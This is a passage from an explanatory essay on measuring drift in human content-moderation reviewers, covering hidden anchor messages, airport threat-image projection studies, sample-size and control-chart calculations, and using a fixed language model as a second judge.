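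Individual markers are less steady than the totals. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Their strictness and consistency changed enough between administrations that it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict either from one administration to the next. A company therefore can't measure a reviewer's boundary once and apply the same correction for years.

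### Test images in airport luggage

Airports hide test items in live work by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags. These images usually appear in 1–4% of bags, and the software records whether the screener responds. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 such images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

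About 100 images per person were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. The average screener saw 345 images in six months, so it was feasible at first to score each person. This became harder as nearly everyone came to find most of the weapons, and by the last six months a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images.

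The scores also predicted performance in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. They found a higher share of the projected images, some of which look artificial. Results on projected images therefore overestimate the share of real threats that screeners catch, but they still indicate which screeners are better at catching them.

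The method is seriously limited as a measure of drift because the system records hits and misses but not false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from skill or from familiarity with the images. Without false alarms, they also could not calculate c, so they could not rule out that screeners had become more willing to say yes. A platform can avoid this problem by hiding harmless test items as well as harmful ones.

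### Choosing anchor items

For a flagging system, the anchors could be a few hundred real messages with identifying details changed, and they should cover the whole scale of severity, from friendly banter to explicit plans. Many people would first judge each message independently, and the share who said yes would give its place on the scale. A second set of people should then judge the chosen anchors to establish the starting rates, because the first shares are imprecise. If ten people judge a message and three say yes, the true share could easily be 15% or 50%, so some messages that looked borderline at first will look different the next time even if nobody's boundary has moved.

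Most anchors should be borderline, because verdicts on them change most when the boundary moves. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each period needs approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent verdicts. For a rise from 30% to 40%, n is about 350. At half a minute per message, that is about three hours of reviewing. The table applies the same shift in the boundary to other anchors.

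| Share who say yes at first | Share after the shift | Verdicts needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 3,300 |
| 10% | 14.7% | 750 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |
| 50% | 60.9% | 320 |
| 70% | 78.4% | 420 |
| 95% | 96.7% | 2,100 |

Smaller shifts cost much more. A rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400 verdicts per period.

The figures are correct only if verdicts are independent, but verdicts from one person tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer gives m verdicts and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a ρ of 0.05 and 35 verdicts each, the 350 becomes about 950, from 27 reviewers. With ten verdicts each, it becomes about 510, from 51 reviewers, so it is better to show a few anchors to many people than many anchors to a few. If the same people take part in both periods, their lasting differences cancel out and the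 increase is smaller, but some of it remains if some people drift more than others.

The anchors also need to cover several kinds of threat, because a single scale of severity can miss outward creep.

Anchors should appear in the ordinary queue, with a saved copy of the surrounding conversation and dates that look current. The software has to record reviewers' verdicts on them without acting on anyone's account. For a team that handles 50,000 flags a month, 500 anchors would make up 1% of the queue. That is too few to change prevalence much, and the most severe anchors would not widen the range of cases reviewers see enough to steady their judgment.

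### Separating a moved boundary from careless work

The verdicts can go into a regression like the one Levari and colleagues used for coloured dots:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁s + b₂t + b₃st + u_r

The anchor's severity is s, in points above or below the original boundary, and t is the number of months since the start. The term u_r allows for each reviewer's usual leaning. A positive b₂ means reviewers say yes more often to messages at the original boundary. A negative b₃ means severity has less influence on their verdicts, as happens when people become careless or tired.

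In the table, b₀ is 0 and b₁ is 0.1. For the team with a wider category, b₂ is 0.1 and b₃ is 0. For the less consistent team, b₂ is 0 and b₃ is −0.005.

| Anchor | Yes at the start | Yes after six months, wider category | Yes after six months, less consistent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points below the boundary | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| At the boundary | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 20 points above the boundary | 88% | 93% | 80% |

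A company that used only mild anchors would see the same rise, from 12% to 20%, in both teams. It needs anchors above the boundary to tell that one team has moved its boundary by six points and the other has not moved it. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) makes a related distinction between changes in examination markers' accuracy and changes in how they use the categories of a scale.

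### An alarm rule

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, can show when a change is too large to be chance. Suppose reviewers confirmed 30% of the mildly borderline anchors during a baseline of several months, and now give 350 verdicts on such anchors each month. By chance alone, the monthly figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the baseline, at roughly 23% and 37%. A stable team would fall outside them in about one month in 370. Ten policy categories, each with its own chart, would together produce a false alarm about every three years.

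This rule catches sudden jumps but is slow to catch gradual drift. Adding up small excesses works better:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + p_t − 31.2)

Here p_t is this month's percentage. The chart subtracts 31.2 instead of 30 so that ordinary variation does not accumulate, and someone investigates when S exceeds 12. A second sum, which counts shortfalls, would detect a narrowing category. If the true rate rises by half a percentage point a month, and we ignore random variation, the cumulative rule gives an alarm in month 9, when the rate is 34.5%, and the three-standard-error rule gives one in month 15.

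After an alarm, it would make sense to keep the recent labels out of the classifier's training data until someone has found the cause, so that the shift doesn't pass into the next version. The new boundary could be better than the old one if reviewers have learned to recognise real threats that they used to dismiss, much as clinicians came to recognise autism in girls. The people responsible for the policy would have to decide whether to write the new boundary into it or bring reviewers back to the old one.

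### When anchors mislead

Reviewers who recognise an anchor may repeat their old answer, which would hide a change in their judgment. They may also realise that the item is a test and take more care over it. The simplest protection is a pool large enough that no reviewer sees the same anchor twice within, say, a year. Comparing different reviewers' answers to an anchor at different times still shows whether the team's judgment has shifted. The airport in the study by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but familiarity remained a possible reason for its rising hit rate. A platform may therefore need to replace anchors faster.

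Replacing anchors also removes those that have gone out of date. If a once-harmless emoji has become a code for violence, reviewers are right to change their verdict on it. New anchors should enter while most of the old ones are still in use, so that the same reviewers judge both sets and the series can continue. Drift can also be distinguished from outdated content, because a moving boundary changes verdicts on most borderline anchors, while a new meaning changes verdicts only on the anchors that contain it. Specialists should identify outdated anchors before seeing which verdicts have shifted, or they may be tempted to explain away real drift.

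Platforms should keep a dated log of new policies, training sessions, classifier versions and thresholds, because changing any of these could affect how reviewers judge content or which content reaches them. NAEP's statisticians published no comparison between the 2008 arts tests and earlier years because the scoring procedures had changed. A platform can likewise start a new baseline after a policy change, or it can continue the existing series, as Pinterest does. Dobi and colleagues explain that the company records which version of a policy produced each label and periodically relabels older content under the current version.

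Feedback on the anchors can also move the boundary they are supposed to measure, as the contests on DiagnosUs suggest. Airports accept this problem and tell screeners at once whether a weapon was a projection, because the images are meant to keep screeners alert as well as to test them. A platform that wants to keep reviewers alert and also measure drift should use a separate set of items for each purpose, and give no feedback on the anchors.

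### New reviewers and unflagged messages

Comparing veteran reviewers with new ones can also help detect drift, because new reviewers have not spent months looking at the queue. If veterans confirm 40% of the borderline anchors and new reviewers with the same training confirm 30%, the veterans may have drifted. Detecting such a gap takes about 350 verdicts from each group.

Comparing veterans with recruits is weaker evidence of drift than repeated verdicts from the same people. Veterans may know more about threats, and the strictest or most lenient of their original colleagues may have left. Training with many clear violations can also make recruits unusually ready to judge something a violation. If veterans do the training, they may pass on a boundary that has already moved, and the two groups will then agree despite the drift. A better design gives each intake the same anchors at the end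 of training and again at intervals, and compares its later verdicts with its earlier ones. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou had suitable records for markers of a Finnish speaking test, covering 104 raters and 59,899 examinees in 45 sessions from 2009 to 2019. They examined how strictness related to different types of experience and to whether markers had skipped sessions. A platform could look for similar effects after its reviewers take long breaks.

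Reviewers have to see some unflagged messages to learn which threats the classifier no longer flags, because neither anchors nor recruits reveal this. In the earlier example of a million messages, the classifier left 972,200 unflagged, of which 2,000 were threats. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain about two threats. Even reviewers with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly confirm about ten other messages as threats, so most of the apparent threats in the sample would be mistakes.

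Pinterest samples more efficiently by making an item more likely to be chosen the more often users saw it and the higher its risk score from the company's safety models. It then weights each chosen item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the scores make the estimate more precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues report that using the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. With a tenfold gain, a platform's sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain about 20 threats instead of two.

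A rise in confirmed threats among unflagged messages could still come from changes in users, the classifier or the reviewers. Anchors can help separate these causes because they provide current hit and false-alarm rates for correcting the estimate.

### A fixed language model as a second judge

A language model that judges each message separately carries nothing over from one message to the next, so a run of harmless messages cannot widen its category. If engineers keep the model and its instructions unchanged, it can serve as a second judge with a fixed boundary. Pinterest's system for measuring prevalence already has most of the parts needed for this.

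In that system, a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each of three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues describe. At that volume, the company can detect a week-to-week change of 5–6.5% of the average level, with the same power and significance level as in the anchor calculation. If 1% of views went to violating content, a 5% increase would bring that share to 1.05%. When a weekly change exceeds the threshold for its policy, the system alerts an employee.

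Dobi and colleagues find that at this scale, ambiguous cases and changing topics cause more of the daily variation in many policy areas than sampling error does, and that adding labels does not help when the decisions themselves are poor. People therefore check a random subsample of the model's labels every day. The company also records which model, instructions and policy produced each label, and stays on one version of the model when the supplier allows it.

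The human checks could also reveal drift among the reviewers. Suppose reviewers and the model both classify the same 1,000 messages from the queue each month. At first, reviewers confirm 30 that the model rejects and reject 30 that it confirms. Six months later, the figures are 60 and 15. If users had only become more threatening, both would have confirmed more messages, but the disagreements would have had no obvious reason to become lopsided. The pattern therefore suggests that the reviewers' boundary has moved. This test uses reviewers' ordinary work instead of a few hundred anchors.

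But the model's knowledge stays fixed along with its boundary. If users invent a new code word for violence, reviewers will learn it and the model will not, and the disagreements will become lopsided as they would if reviewers had drifted. Older anchors do not contain the new word, so if verdicts on them have not changed, new language is a more likely explanation than drift.

Keeping the second judge fixed is also difficult. Suppliers withdraw old models, and a replacement may have a different boundary, so engineers should run both versions on the anchors before they switch. Pinterest tests its model at intervals on refreshed sets of specialists' labels, so any drift among the specialists could reach the model if engineers adjusted its instructions to match. To prevent this, a platform could keep one copy of the model that nobody adjusts. Reviewers should not see that copy's verdicts before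 they decide, because the radiologists who saw an AI's answers moved almost halfway towards its boundary.
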